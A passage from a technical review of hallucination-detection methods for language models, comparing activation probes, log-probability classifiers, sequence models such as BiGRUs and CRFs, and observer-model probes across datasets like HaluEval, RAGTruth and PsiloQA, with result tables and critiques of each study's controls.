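The DRIFT in this table is Hussain and Kantarcioglu's detector. It averages the activations of the answer's tokens at each of four upper layers, subtracts these averages from one another in pairs, and gives the differences to a logistic regression, which has 49,164 inputs for Llama-3.3-70B. Bhatnagar and colleagues published a different, single-layer detector under the same name. DRIFT-logp is the classifier on log-probability statistics and doesn't use activations.

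The most convincing evidence of an artefact is that DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 in a second run on HaluEval, in which the model wrote its own answers. The word-overlap control is less convincing because it uses the reference answer. If the correct answer is the reference itself, its similarity is 1 by definition, and any false answer with different wording will score lower. A probe could make the same comparison only if the reference were in its prompt.

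A fairer control is a classifier that sees the answer but not the question or the source, and this control casts doubt on HaluBench too. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) reports that a simple word-frequency classifier of this kind reached an AUROC of 0.84 on the unfiltered dataset. The two activation probes scored only 0.07 higher, at 0.91, although the comparison is rough because Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a sample of 500 items. They also found that detectors needed only about 20 training examples to do well on HaluBench, as one would expect if hallucinated and faithful answers differ in some obvious way.

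DRIFT, SAPLMA and HaMI all lose their advantage on RAGTruth, where Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that no method does significantly better than chance. They report scores from 0.43 to 0.57, but their table also contains a 0.39 and a 0.78. Their sample has 153 hallucinated and 347 correct answers. This is close to the hallucination rate of RAGTruth's news and question-answering tasks, so the sample probably contains no business descriptions, which would explain why the task type did not help the probes.

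It doesn't explain why they found no signal at all. Dubanowska and colleagues' linear probes reached 0.64 to 0.69 on those two tasks. The results in *Grounding Probes* (2026) imply at least 0.74 on RAGTruth summaries for probes trained on the full training split. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had about 400 training answers for 49,164 inputs. None of their 12 models wrote the RAGTruth answers, so the probes used activations from observer models. The near-chance scores are therefore probably due as much to this experiment's setup as to the limits of activations.

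The same caution applies to the older methods that Hussain and Kantarcioglu report as failures. They reduced HalluShift to a single number, the cosine distance between two layers, which scored 0.43 on TruthfulQA. Dasgupta and colleagues' full version scored 0.90. Some of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's numbers also conflict. DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu, a set of medical questions, is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another.

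### The log-probability classifier in PARALLAX

Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that output signals fail because models assign high probabilities to wrong tokens, so detectors must use activations. Their evidence is that the mean log-probability hardly differs between correct and hallucinated answers. But their own classifier, which uses the mean, minimum, variance, slope and entropy of the log-probabilities across the answer, did much better than the mean alone.

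On HaluBench, the activation probe beat the mean log-probability by 0.35 but beat this classifier by only 0.15. On TruthfulQA, the corresponding leads were 0.22 and 0.11. About half of the apparent advantage of activations on these two datasets therefore came from comparing a trained detector with an untrained one. On RAGTruth, the classifier scored 0.52 and the probe 0.47, but both scores are consistent with chance.

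The way a dataset was built can distort results from log-probabilities as well as activations, because false answers written by another model can have unusual values of both. The classifier reached 0.87 on both HaluEval and MedHallu, whose labels come from answer pairs, but only 0.52 on RAGTruth.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained DRIFT on each dataset and tested it on the other five. The 30 transfer scores average 0.50, which is chance. The best was 0.73, from training on HaluEval and testing on HaluBench. They cite this score as evidence that probes transfer between datasets built in the same way, but they classify HaluEval as teacher-forced and HaluBench as live-generated.

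### Training on more varied data

Probes may fail on new data because they learned the peculiarities of a single training dataset. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) found that probes trained only on TruthfulQA failed on other data, and proposed training on many datasets together. If topic and style no longer predict the label across the collection, the probe must rely on other features. About 800 examples from each dataset were enough for this training.

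Bhatnagar and colleagues report much better transfer than Dubanowska and colleagues do. They trained their detector on one of four question sets and tested it on the others. They always used layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B so that the test data could not influence the choice of layer. Most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 from the question alone, and between 0.75 and 0.93 with the answer. Training on all four sets together gave good results on each.

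These datasets were fairly similar. All four test knowledge without a supporting document, and the same generator wrote the answers and the same judge labelled them. A probe that recognised obscure subjects could do well on several of them. Bhatnagar and colleagues didn't include a logit detector or a text classifier in the transfer test, so the test shows that their detector transfers but not that it keeps an advantage.

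Other work from 2026 suggests that success depends on how far the data move and on which part of the activations a detector uses:

- *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers on individual neurons in five models. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a subject area and 0.563 when the classifier moved to another of the six areas.
- *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) describes probes trained on TriviaQA and tested on conversational questions and questions about named entities. They scored 5 to 16 points below probes trained on the new data, but 20 to 30 points above probability-based baselines.
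- *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) separates question and answer representations into orthogonal parts. After training on three general question sets, its detector beat SAPLMA by more than 10 AUROC points on biomedical questions with all four generators.
- In *Grounding Probes*, detectors trained on RAGTruth reached 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval questions, but only 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries, even though RAGTruth also contains summaries.

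The scores on HaluEval questions were high, but for three of the four observer models they were higher than the scores on RAGTruth itself, so HaluEval's false answers may simply be easier to spot.

Detectors seem to transfer more easily between generators than between tasks. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes trained on one model's text also worked on text from four others. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) found the same across the Qwen and Gemma families on TriviaQA, and larger detector models generally did better.

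### Attention and probabilities in place of activations

Another reply is to change the features. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) built a detector that uses no inner-layer activations. For each token, it takes the attention weights that every head gives to the last few tokens and the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens. A small transformer uses these features to estimate whether a claim in the text is false. In *Truth from uncertainty* (2025), an article from his university, MBZUAI, Shelmanov says they avoided hidden states because a detector that uses them "tends to memorize which topics it handles well and which it doesn't".

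The researchers trained the detector on biographies written by Mistral-7B, which GPT-4o divided into single claims and labelled. The researchers then tested the detector on biographies and on seven new subjects, with 100 prompts each. The table gives PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing gets a score roughly equal to the proportion of false claims, so the baseline differs between subjects.

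| Subject | Random | Mean token entropy | SAPLMA | Factoscope | Attention and probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (training subject) | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
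| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The attention-and-probability detector was best on six of the seven new subjects, and SAPLMA led by 0.01 on the other, landmarks. The comparison with Factoscope, which uses activations, token ranks and similarities between layers, is the most informative because Shelmanov and colleagues gave both detectors the same transformer design. The attention-and-probability detector's lead over Factoscope grew slightly, from 0.05 on biographies to an average of 0.08 on the new subjects.

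But the table is weak evidence that activation probes memorise topics. The new subjects seem to be harder for every method, including those without any training. To compare subjects, we can calculate how much of the distance from random guessing to a perfect score each method covers:

$$\frac{\text{PR-AUC} - \text{random}}{1 - \text{random}}$$

By this measure, the attention-and-probability detector kept 66% of its biography performance on the new subjects, and SAPLMA kept 68%. Mean token entropy kept only 58%, even though it is untrained and so could not have memorised biographies. SAPLMA was better than entropy on six of the seven new subjects, and better than the best of four untrained scores on five. So an activation probe can remain better than simple output scores on new subjects, at least when the format, generator and labelling method stay the same.

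The activation-based detectors had more trouble with a change of language. Shelmanov and colleagues trained detectors on English biographies by Gemma-2-9B and tested them in three other languages. In Chinese, the activation-based detectors SAPLMA and Factoscope scored 0.33 and 0.35, below mean token entropy at 0.44, while the attention-and-probability detector scored 0.54. In Russian and German, all the trained detectors beat entropy.

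They compared different features in the same transformer only on biographies. Activations alone scored 0.582. Attention with probabilities scored 0.642, but adding activations lowered this to 0.589, another case where activations made a detector worse. Detectors with activations began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while those with attention could train for ten passes without overfitting. They did not test probabilities alone, so it is unclear how much the attention weights add.

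More varied training data hardly helped this detector. Training it on six other subjects as well as the biographies, then testing it on a seventh, raised its PR-AUC by at most 0.02.

### Logit thresholds move too

Trained logit detectors can also learn the peculiarities of a dataset. LOS-Net, for example, needed retraining before it could beat simple probability scores on a new dataset. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem with one version of its method, which learns to predict from token probabilities how often repeated answers agree. Its confidence estimates were accurate on familiar data, but worse than the raw token probabilities when it moved from one set of mathematics problems to another.

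An untrained score such as entropy cannot overfit to a topic, but users still have to choose a threshold. Suppose that on one dataset the correct answers have mean entropies of 0.2 and 0.4, and the wrong ones 0.6 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 separates them. On a second dataset, every value is 0.5 higher because the questions allow more varied wording. The AUROC is still 1, but the old threshold flags every answer as wrong.

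*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found the opposite error in a system that answers only when its uncertainty score is good enough. With Qwen and Gemma, a threshold set on MMLU was so strict that the system accepted no answers on ARC, another set of exam questions. The system also accepted no TriviaQA answers with a threshold set on Natural Questions. Transfer alone cannot explain the TriviaQA failure, because thresholds set on labelled TriviaQA answers also failed.

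Detection thresholds also transfer poorly between subjects with different hallucination rates. In *HalluScan* (2026), the rate was 93% on scientific questions and 2.5% on commonsense questions. Thresholds set on subjects with high rates had an F1 of 0.06 on the commonsense questions, where flagging every answer would score 0.05. This happened across six detection methods, and the choice of method mattered less than the hallucination rate.

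A detector that does poorly on new data is easier to repair if only its threshold is wrong than if its scores no longer separate hallucinations from correct answers. Setting a new threshold takes only some labelled answers from the new setting, but no threshold will help if the scores rank answers no better than chance. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) attributes many of its false alarms on new recordings to the threshold, because the attention features still separated good transcripts from bad ones.

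## Does reading tokens in sequence help?

Hallucinations usually extend over several tokens, but Aryal and Akomoize built a logit detector that labelled each token separately. As the next step, they proposed sequence models, which also use the features of neighbouring tokens. Snel and Oh found that the first token of a hallucinated span is often uncertain and the later ones are not, so a sequence model could use the first token to mark the rest of the span.

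### What neighbours can add

*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, a June 2026 preprint by Igor Itkin, measures how strongly hallucinated words cluster in RAGTruth. The corpus has 13,277 hallucinated spans, with a median length of five words and a mean of 9.4. Only about one span in ten is a single word. The probability that a word is hallucinated is 0.902 if the previous word was hallucinated and 0.006 if it was correct.

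In the ideal case, this clustering is very useful. Suppose a feature separates hallucinated tokens from correct ones by 0.8 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.71. Averaging the feature over four tokens with the same label keeps the distance between the two groups the same. If the noise in the four values is independent, averaging also halves its standard deviation, which shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens. The separation then doubles to 1.6 standard deviations, and the AUROC rises to 0.87.

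Real gains are smaller, partly because neighbouring tokens share noise. An obscure topic, for example, can make a whole correct sentence look uncertain. If the noise in any two tokens has a correlation $r$, averaging $n$ tokens multiplies the separation by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}}$$

With four tokens and a correlation of 0.5, the separation grows only to 1.01 and the AUROC to 0.76.

Averaging also blurs the ends of spans. If two of the four tokens are outside the span, the separation is back to 0.8 and averaging has gained nothing. If only the first token has any separation, and it is 0.8, the average has an AUROC of 0.61, lower than the first token alone. A trained sequence model can avoid some of this loss by learning which neighbours to use.

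Itkin calculates that knowing the true label of the previous word would remove 76% of the uncertainty about a word's label, and knowing the true labels of both neighbours would remove 91%. But a detector has only its own estimates of those labels, which can be wrong, so these percentages overstate what it can gain.

### How sequence models process the features

A recurrent network goes through the tokens one at a time and keeps a state, a list of numbers that it updates at every token. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common design, the update is

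$$s_t = (1 - z_t)\,s_{t-1} + z_t\,c_t$$

The network computes a proposed new state, $c_t$, from the current features and the old state. The gate $z_t$, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old state the proposal replaces. Suppose the state is a single suspicion score and the generator has invented a restaurant called "Blue Lagoon". At "Blue", the proposal is 0.9 and the gate is 1, so the state becomes 0.9. At "Lagoon", the proposal and the gate are both 0.1, so the state falls only to 0.82. The network learns from labelled examples when to keep a high score and when to replace it.

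A causal transformer compares each token with itself and every earlier token instead of keeping a running state. It turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1 and uses them to average the tokens' features. At "Lagoon", it could give a weight of 0.8 to "Blue" or to a suspicious token 50 positions back. Detectors usually add information about each token's position, because attention compares tokens by content.

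A bidirectional encoder uses later tokens as well as earlier ones. A transformer is bidirectional if it can attend to every position in the text. A bidirectional GRU (BiGRU) runs two GRUs from opposite ends of the text and combines their states at each token, so it can raise the score of "Blue" because of something suspicious three words later.

A conditional random field (CRF) works on labels. An encoder first gives each token $t$ a score $e_t$ for each possible label. The CRF then adds a transition score $T$ for each pair of neighbouring labels and chooses the label sequence $y$ with the highest total:

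$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_{t} e_t(y_t) + \sum_{t} T(y_{t-1}, y_t)$$

Suppose that "correct" always scores 0, that three tokens score 2.0, −1.5 and 1.5 for "hallucinated", and that each change of label subtracts 1 from the total. Choosing the higher-scoring label for each token separately would make the middle one "correct", for a total of 3.5 − 2 = 1.5. Labelling all three "hallucinated" gives 2.0, the highest possible total. The Viterbi algorithm finds the highest-scoring sequence of labels without trying every combination.

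In this example, the third token affected the label of the second. With only the first two tokens, leaving the second unmarked would have scored 1.0 and marking it 0.5. A CRF that chooses labels this way therefore needs later text, even if the encoder below it is causal. A causal encoder without a CRF can flag a token as soon as the generator writes it, if the token's features are available by then, so a system could stop an answer before the user reads the error. A bidirectional encoder suits finished text or a system that can delay its output.

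### A controlled test on RAGTruth

Itkin's detector computes 33 features for each word without access to the generator. Twenty describe the text, including the word's length, whether it occurs in the source, and how many recent words are absent from the source. Seven come from a natural language inference model, which estimates whether the source supports or contradicts each sentence. Six come from TinyLlama, an observer model with 1.1 billion parameters, and include the word's log-probability and the entropy of the next-word prediction.

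The experiment compared four detectors with the same features, each trained with ten random seeds.

| Detector | Information it can use | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | One word's features, in a weighted sum | 0.730 |
| Feed-forward network | One word's features, in any combination | 0.765 |
| BiGRU, words shuffled | All words, in random order | 0.791 |
| BiGRU | All words, in their real order | 0.840 |

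The BiGRU beat logistic regression by 11 points, of which 4.9 (44%) came from reading the tokens in their real order. Another 3.5 points came from capacity, since the feed-forward network gained that much over logistic regression with about as many parameters as the BiGRU (112,000 against 121,000). Access to the other tokens in any order added the remaining 2.6 points, perhaps because it helps to know whether the response as a whole looks suspicious.

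The 4.9 points may be an underestimate, because the shuffled network still had some information about order. Each shuffled word kept its features, which include its original position and running averages over the preceding text. The figure may also be an overestimate, because a GRU is not designed for unordered input and a more suitable network might have scored above 0.791. Logistic regression also used the running averages, so even the simplest detector in the comparison had some information about neighbouring words.

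Making the sequence model larger did not help. A BiGRU with 15,000 parameters reached 0.837, while one with 2.9 million reached 0.826. With a better training schedule, five sequence models, including Mamba (a newer alternative to the transformer), scored between 0.843 and 0.845. A small transformer reached 0.827 and a convolutional network 0.833. Itkin concludes that the features, not the design of the sequence model, now limit performance.

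Using neighbouring words mattered more than the choice of features. In a single-seed run, the BiGRU scored 0.832 with the 20 text features and 0.845 with all 33, while logistic regression scored 0.702 and 0.730. None of the text features is a probability, so most of the detector's performance does not depend on logits. TinyLlama's entropy alone had an AUROC of only 0.551. The experiment shows that reading tokens in sequence helps with these features, but not that it would improve a detector that already has the generator's output scores, because the generator's own logits were not among the inputs.

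Task type inflated response-level scores on RAGTruth, but it explains little of the BiGRU's token-level performance. The BiGRU did well within each task, with an AUROC of 0.887 on question answering, 0.828 on business descriptions and 0.760 on summaries. Business descriptions are more likely than other responses to contain errors, but their share of hallucinated tokens is not especially high.

### Middles of spans, beginnings and new data

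Using neighbouring tokens helped the BiGRU more in the middle of hallucinated spans than at their starts. In Itkin's test, logistic regression found 52% of span starts to within three words and the BiGRU found 30%, although the BiGRU's detections were more often right (17% against 10%). The BiGRU's average score was already 0.50 just before a span began and rose to 0.62 fifteen words into it, so it often raised the scores of correct words next to an error.

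A detector can rank words fairly well and still be poor at marking complete errors. At a decision threshold of 0.5, a BiGRU trained with the standard settings found about 65% of hallucinated words, but only 16% of the words it flagged were hallucinated. Its F1 on whole spans was 0.394, compared with a published 0.589 for LettuceDetect, a much larger encoder that other researchers fine-tuned on the text itself.

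The sequence model's advantage also shrank on new data from PsiloQA, a question-answering dataset in which 53% of the tokens are hallucinated, compared with 5.6% in RAGTruth.

| Training data | Test data | Logistic regression | BiGRU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | RAGTruth | 0.730 | 0.840 | 0.110 |
| PsiloQA | RAGTruth | 0.692 | 0.744 | 0.052 |
| RAGTruth | PsiloQA | 0.618 | 0.634 | 0.016 |

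The BiGRU learns, among other things, how often errors occur and how long they last, which depends on the generators, the tasks and the annotators. A model trained on rare, short error spans is probably poorly suited to text in which half the words are wrong. Changing only the generator hurt performance less. When Itkin trained the BiGRU on text from five of RAGTruth's six generators and tested it on the sixth, it averaged an AUROC of 0.808 and beat logistic regression for every generator.

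### Log-probabilities and attention as a sequence

*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) tests the idea more directly on output-level signals. It treats the log-probabilities of a response as a time series and feeds them to a GRU with five million parameters, which makes one prediction for the whole response. One version uses log-probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B and the other uses those from Qwen 2.5 7B. Shapiro and colleagues report that the GRU outperforms a fine-tuned ModernBERT, a bidirectional text encoder 30 times as large.

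That comparison changes the input, the model's size and how the model processes the sequence all at once, so it does not isolate the effect of token order. Training the same GRU on shuffled log-probabilities would be a better test. LOS-Net also processes output probabilities as a sequence, but it does not establish whether their order helps either.

Attention features also gain from a sequence model. Lookback Lens, an earlier detector, calculates how each attention head divides a token's attention between the source and the text written so far, and gives these ratios to a logistic regression. Itkin replaced the logistic regression with a BiGRU and tested both on RAGTruth responses from open models. The AUROC rose from 0.726 to 0.838 with Qwen3-14B as the observer, and from 0.699 to 0.822 with TinyLlama. Adding the 33 other features to the Qwen3-14B ratios raised the AUROC to 0.866.

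The gains of 11 and 12 points are about as large as the gain on the original features, so the benefit of a sequence model is not limited to those features. But this comparison did not include a feed-forward network or a shuffled BiGRU, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from token order and how much from model capacity.

Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, combine a transformer and a CRF. They feed each RAGTruth response and its source to an observer model, Llama-3-8B, and calculate three values for each of its 1,024 attention heads:

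- the average attention that a token receives from itself and later tokens;
- how evenly that attention is spread over those tokens;
- how evenly the token spreads its own attention over itself and earlier tokens.

Each token has 3,072 numbers. A linear layer reduces them to a shorter list, a transformer encoder combines information across positions, and a CRF assigns the labels. The table shows token-level F1 in points.

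| Detector | Question answering | Business descriptions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer and CRF, average attention only | 54.6 | 54.2 | 40.5 |
| Transformer and CRF, all three values | 56.3 | 55.3 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned to find spans | 59.7 | 50.4 | 41.6 |
| Lookback Lens, windows of eight tokens | 20.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The first two rows differ only in the detector's input features, and the two extra values added between 1.1 and 2.2 points. The gain on question answering may be larger, because the published precision and recall for the smaller set of features imply an F1 of 50.4, not 54.6.

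The large lead over Lookback Lens is weak evidence that reading tokens in sequence helps. Ogasa and Arase found that Lookback Lens almost always predicted the majority class, "not hallucinated". In Itkin's test, the same kind of features with the same kind of classifier reached an AUROC of 0.726, so they ranked tokens much better than chance. An F1 of zero therefore probably reflects a poor threshold for a rare class.

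Ogasa and Arase tuned the transformer's depth between 2 and 16 layers, but they did not test a detector without the transformer or one with the tokens shuffled. They mention that a linear layer did worse than the CRF but do not give the scores. Their results therefore do not show how much token order and model capacity each contribute.

### What a CRF adds

A CRF should help most when an encoder produces gaps and isolated labels within a span. Itkin added a CRF to three encoders and found that the way scores are extracted from it matters greatly. The usual method applies softmax to the encoder's scores for each token, which ignores the CRF's transitions between labels. It gave the BiGRU with a CRF an AUROC of 0.666. The correct method, the forward–backward algorithm, sums over all possible label sequences to find the probability that a token is hallucinated, and it gave the same detector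 an AUROC of 0.845.

That is about the same as the BiGRU without a CRF, which averaged 0.840. The transformer scored 0.818 with a CRF and 0.819 without. An LSTM, a recurrent network similar to a GRU, scored 0.807 with a CRF and 0.835 without. When the encoder already combined information from both directions, the CRF did not improve the ranking of words, though it might still have improved the boundaries of spans.

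A CRF made a much bigger difference in Preiß's (2025) master's thesis, *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, where the classifiers processed each token separately. The thesis used ReFact, a set of 1,001 science questions from an online forum. Each question has a correct answer and a version of that answer in which a person or program changed a sentence or key phrases to make it false. Llama-3.1-8B processed the answers as an observer, and six kinds of classifier used its activations.

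Preiß compared three ways of labelling the tokens. The simplest, IO, marks each token as inside or outside a hallucinated span. BIO adds a separate label for the first token of a span. BIOES also adds one for the last token and one for a single-token span. BIO labels a three-token span B, I, I, and BIOES labels it B, I, E. The table shows the token-level F1 of each classifier with a CRF.

| Activations used | IO | BIO | BIOES |
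|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, same small network for each | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| The same, with similarities between layers | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Middle layer | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Last layer | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| All layers, joined into one list | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| All layers, a separate classifier for each | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

With the same activations and classifiers, adding a CRF raised the average F1 from 0.03 to 0.22, but a lower threshold for marking tokens as hallucinated might have recovered some of that difference without modelling neighbouring labels. Without a CRF, each token got its most probable label, which was nearly always "outside" because only about 4% of the tokens were hallucinated. Marking every token as hallucinated would have scored about 0.08, better than the average of these classifiers.

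The CRF also changed the training objective from predicting each token's label to predicting the whole label sequence. Preiß reports no AUROC for this task, so we can't separate the benefit of the transitions from the effects of the threshold and the objective. The comparison of labelling schemes is even weaker. BIO had the highest average score, 0.27, but every score comes from a single training run, and the scores of the classifier that joined all the layers ranged from 0.00 with IO to 0.32 with BIO.

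### Encoder layers over activations

In Itkin's tests on two of RAGTruth's generators, a BiGRU detected hallucinations better than a linear probe, although activations already contain information from earlier tokens, which might leave less for a sequence model to add. With activations from four layers of each generator, replacing the linear probe with a BiGRU raised the AUROC from 0.543 to 0.637 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.574 to 0.631 for Mistral-7B. When all 32 Llama layers were tested separately on a smaller sample, the best layer scored 0.527 with a linear probe and 0.590 with a BiGRU.

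A sequence model can therefore improve an activation probe, but these probes were poor to begin with. The linear probe may have overfitted because it had more than 16,000 uncompressed inputs. The BiGRU also has more capacity than a linear probe, and there was no version with shuffled tokens to separate the effect of capacity from that of token order.

The most recent example comes from SHROOM-Visions, a 2026 shared task on finding hallucinated spans in answers about images. Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues at the Finnish research centre VTT trained probes on the activations of Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images and text (*Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, 2026). They put transformer encoder layers before the final classifier so that information could pass between tokens.

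Every probe that Ehsan and colleagues trained had these encoder layers, so they had no baseline for measuring the effect of sequence processing. They found that replacing the linear classifier on top with a small network helped slightly. Giving the probe a compressed version of the activations at the image positions helped a lot, but that gain came from the added input, not from the order of the answer's tokens.

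They also compared a simple design that mixes information from all layers with one that adds outputs for the start and end of a span, for single tokens and for the whole response. The table shows the intersection-over-union on held-out answers.

| Probe | English | French | Italian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, simpler design | 0.380 | 0.384 | 0.402 | 0.455 |
| 4B model, extra outputs | 0.381 | 0.393 | 0.403 | 0.461 |
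| 8B model, simpler design | 0.374 | 0.398 | 0.408 | 0.459 |
| 8B model, extra outputs | 0.376 | 0.409 | 0.417 | 0.462 |

The extra outputs, which include explicit span boundaries, raised the score by at most 0.011. Ehsan and colleagues suggest that performance depends on the activations and not on the probe's architecture. That may be true of the designs they compared, but all four probes contained encoder layers, so the results do not show that those layers were unnecessary. The labels also limited what any design could gain, because between 80% and 86% of the hallucinated characters, depending on the language, were marked by only one of three annotators.

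### Forwards, backwards or both

Of these studies, only Itkin's compares reading directions. It trained a forward GRU, a backward GRU and a BiGRU on the same 33 features.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward network, one word at a time | 0.765 |
| Forward GRU | 0.802 |
| Backward GRU | 0.817 |
| BiGRU | 0.840 |

A GRU that read the tokens forwards scored 3.7 points higher than the feed-forward network, and reading them backwards as well added another 3.8. A BiGRU has more parameters than a one-directional GRU of the same width, but the 15,000-parameter BiGRU scored 0.837, so size is unlikely to explain the second gain. Later text appears to contain evidence missing from earlier text.

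The backward GRU may have beaten the forward one because, as Itkin points out, the features include running averages that already summarise the earlier words, making a forward pass partly redundant. On raw log-probabilities, which lack these summaries, the forward GRU might do relatively better. On activations it would probably do relatively worse, since a causal language model's activations already contain information from earlier tokens, but no study here tests this.

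The forward GRU is not truly causal either, because some of its features depend on text the generator has not yet written. One is the word's position divided by the length of the finished response, and others describe whether the source supports the complete sentence. A detector that ran during generation would have to drop or estimate these features, so its AUROC would probably be lower than 0.802. Ogasa and Arase's attention features have the same limitation. Their observer is a causal model, but the features include the attention a token receives from later tokens, which is unknown until those tokens exist.

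None of these studies ran a clean test of autoregressive against bidirectional encoding, which would train one transformer twice, with and without access to later positions, on features that depend only on the text so far. Itkin's experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a bidirectional GRU outperforms a forward one on finished text.

A detector could also wait for a few more words before labelling each word. If Itkin's transition probabilities hold along the whole text, the correlation between the labels of two words falls to about a third when they are ten words apart. A convolutional network that combined only nearby words reached 0.813, three-quarters of the way from logistic regression to the BiGRU. A delay of about ten words might therefore give most of the benefit of later text.

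## Can another autoregressive model read the text instead?

Instead of a small sequence model over numeric features, a detector can use a full language model that reads the text. Researchers use such a model as an observer in four steps:

1. Join the source, the question and the response into one text, in that order.
2. Run the observer over it once, without generating anything.
3. Take the activations at one layer for some or all of the response's tokens.
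4. Turn them into a score with a probe.

Because the observer is causal, the source has to come before the response, or the response's activations could contain nothing about it.

An observer model can process text from closed generators such as GPT-4, but it cannot measure the generator's uncertainty. Suppose two generators both answer that the capital of South Carolina is Columbia, one with high probability and the other with low probability. The observer's activations are identical because the text is the same. The missing information matters most for questions without documents, where the observer has to rely on what it learned in training. When there is a source, whether it supports the response depends only on those two texts, and the observer has both, so the generator's uncertainty would just be an extra clue.

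### News summaries and contradictory stories

*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) used Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters as observers. The probe is a logistic regression on the activation at the full stop of the last sentence. For two sets of news articles, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, a GPT-4.1 model wrote sentences that were either faithful to the article or contained an invented detail. For the 2,000 short stories in ContraTales, o4-mini wrote endings that either fit the story or contradicted it, for example by having a bald man go for a haircut.

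The probe had an F1 of 0.99 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.97 on XSum, 5 to 8 points above Lookback Lens, the best alternative. On ContraTales it reached 0.75 with the 9-billion-parameter observer and 0.84 with the largest one, while a measure of word overlap scored 0.66. If half of the endings are contradictory, flagging every ending would score 0.67, so word overlap was no better than that and 0.75 is a modest improvement.

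The news scores may be too high, because GPT-4.1 was told to make up the false sentences, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that such sentences may have recognisable patterns. A probe trained on one news set lost little accuracy on the other, but the false sentences in both came from the same kind of model with the same instructions, so a probe that relied on their style would have transferred too. The baselines don't include a probe that reads the sentence without the article, which would have tested for this.

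The probe may also respond to repetition. When O'Neill and colleagues ran it on a million passages of ordinary text, the lowest-scoring passages were consistently repetitive. They also added the probe's direction to the activations of Gemma-2-2B as it began a summary, which raised the model's hallucination rate to 86%. Subtracting the direction gave a hallucination rate of 35%, but the repetition rate rose to 84%. A news summary that repeats the article is usually faithful to it, so a probe that measured only repetition would still do well on news.

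Training the 9-billion-parameter observer further on 1,000 correct ContraTales endings raised the probe's F1 from 0.75 to 0.89. However, if half of the 2,000 endings are correct, the observer was trained on every correct ending, including those in the test data. The probe could then have improved by detecting which endings the observer had already seen.

### One probe for six generators

*RAGTruth* contains naturally occurring hallucinations labelled by people, which avoids the problem of errors written on request. In *Grounding Probes*, an October 2026 preprint, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski trained observer probes on *RAGTruth*'s 15,090 training responses and tested them on the other 2,700. They write that they know of no earlier probe on a separate observer, although O'Neill and colleagues had published one in 2025.

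They averaged the response tokens' activations at one middle layer, standardised the average and used PCA to compress it to 512 numbers for a logistic regression. The main comparison is with LettuceDetect, a bidirectional text encoder that Kovács and Recski (2025) fine-tuned on the same corpus to label each token.

| Detector | AUROC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | Milliseconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
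| LettuceDetect, base | 0.840 | 0.751 | 53 |
| LettuceDetect, large | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 0.738 | 60 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 7B | 0.884 | 0.752 | 119 |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.888 | 0.755 | 120 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 |
| 14B probe and large LettuceDetect | 0.924 | 0.820 | 198 |

The times are for an A100 GPU. The last one assumes that the two detectors run in parallel without slowing each other down, but in a trial on two GPUs, running them in parallel took a third longer than that.

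All four probes ranked responses better than LettuceDetect, and the smallest observer was nearly as good as the largest. At the default threshold, however, the large LettuceDetect had a higher F1 than any probe. Most of the 14B probe's lead in AUROC came from summaries, where it scored 0.838 and LettuceDetect scored 0.746. The two scored almost the same on question answering (0.858 and 0.855), and LettuceDetect was better on business descriptions (0.897 against 0.880).

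Task type accounts for only a small part of the probe's score, which averages 0.859 across the three tasks, compared with 0.894 for all responses together. Response length alone had an AUROC of 0.664, but the probe still reached 0.881 when Rathmayr and colleagues compared only responses of similar length.

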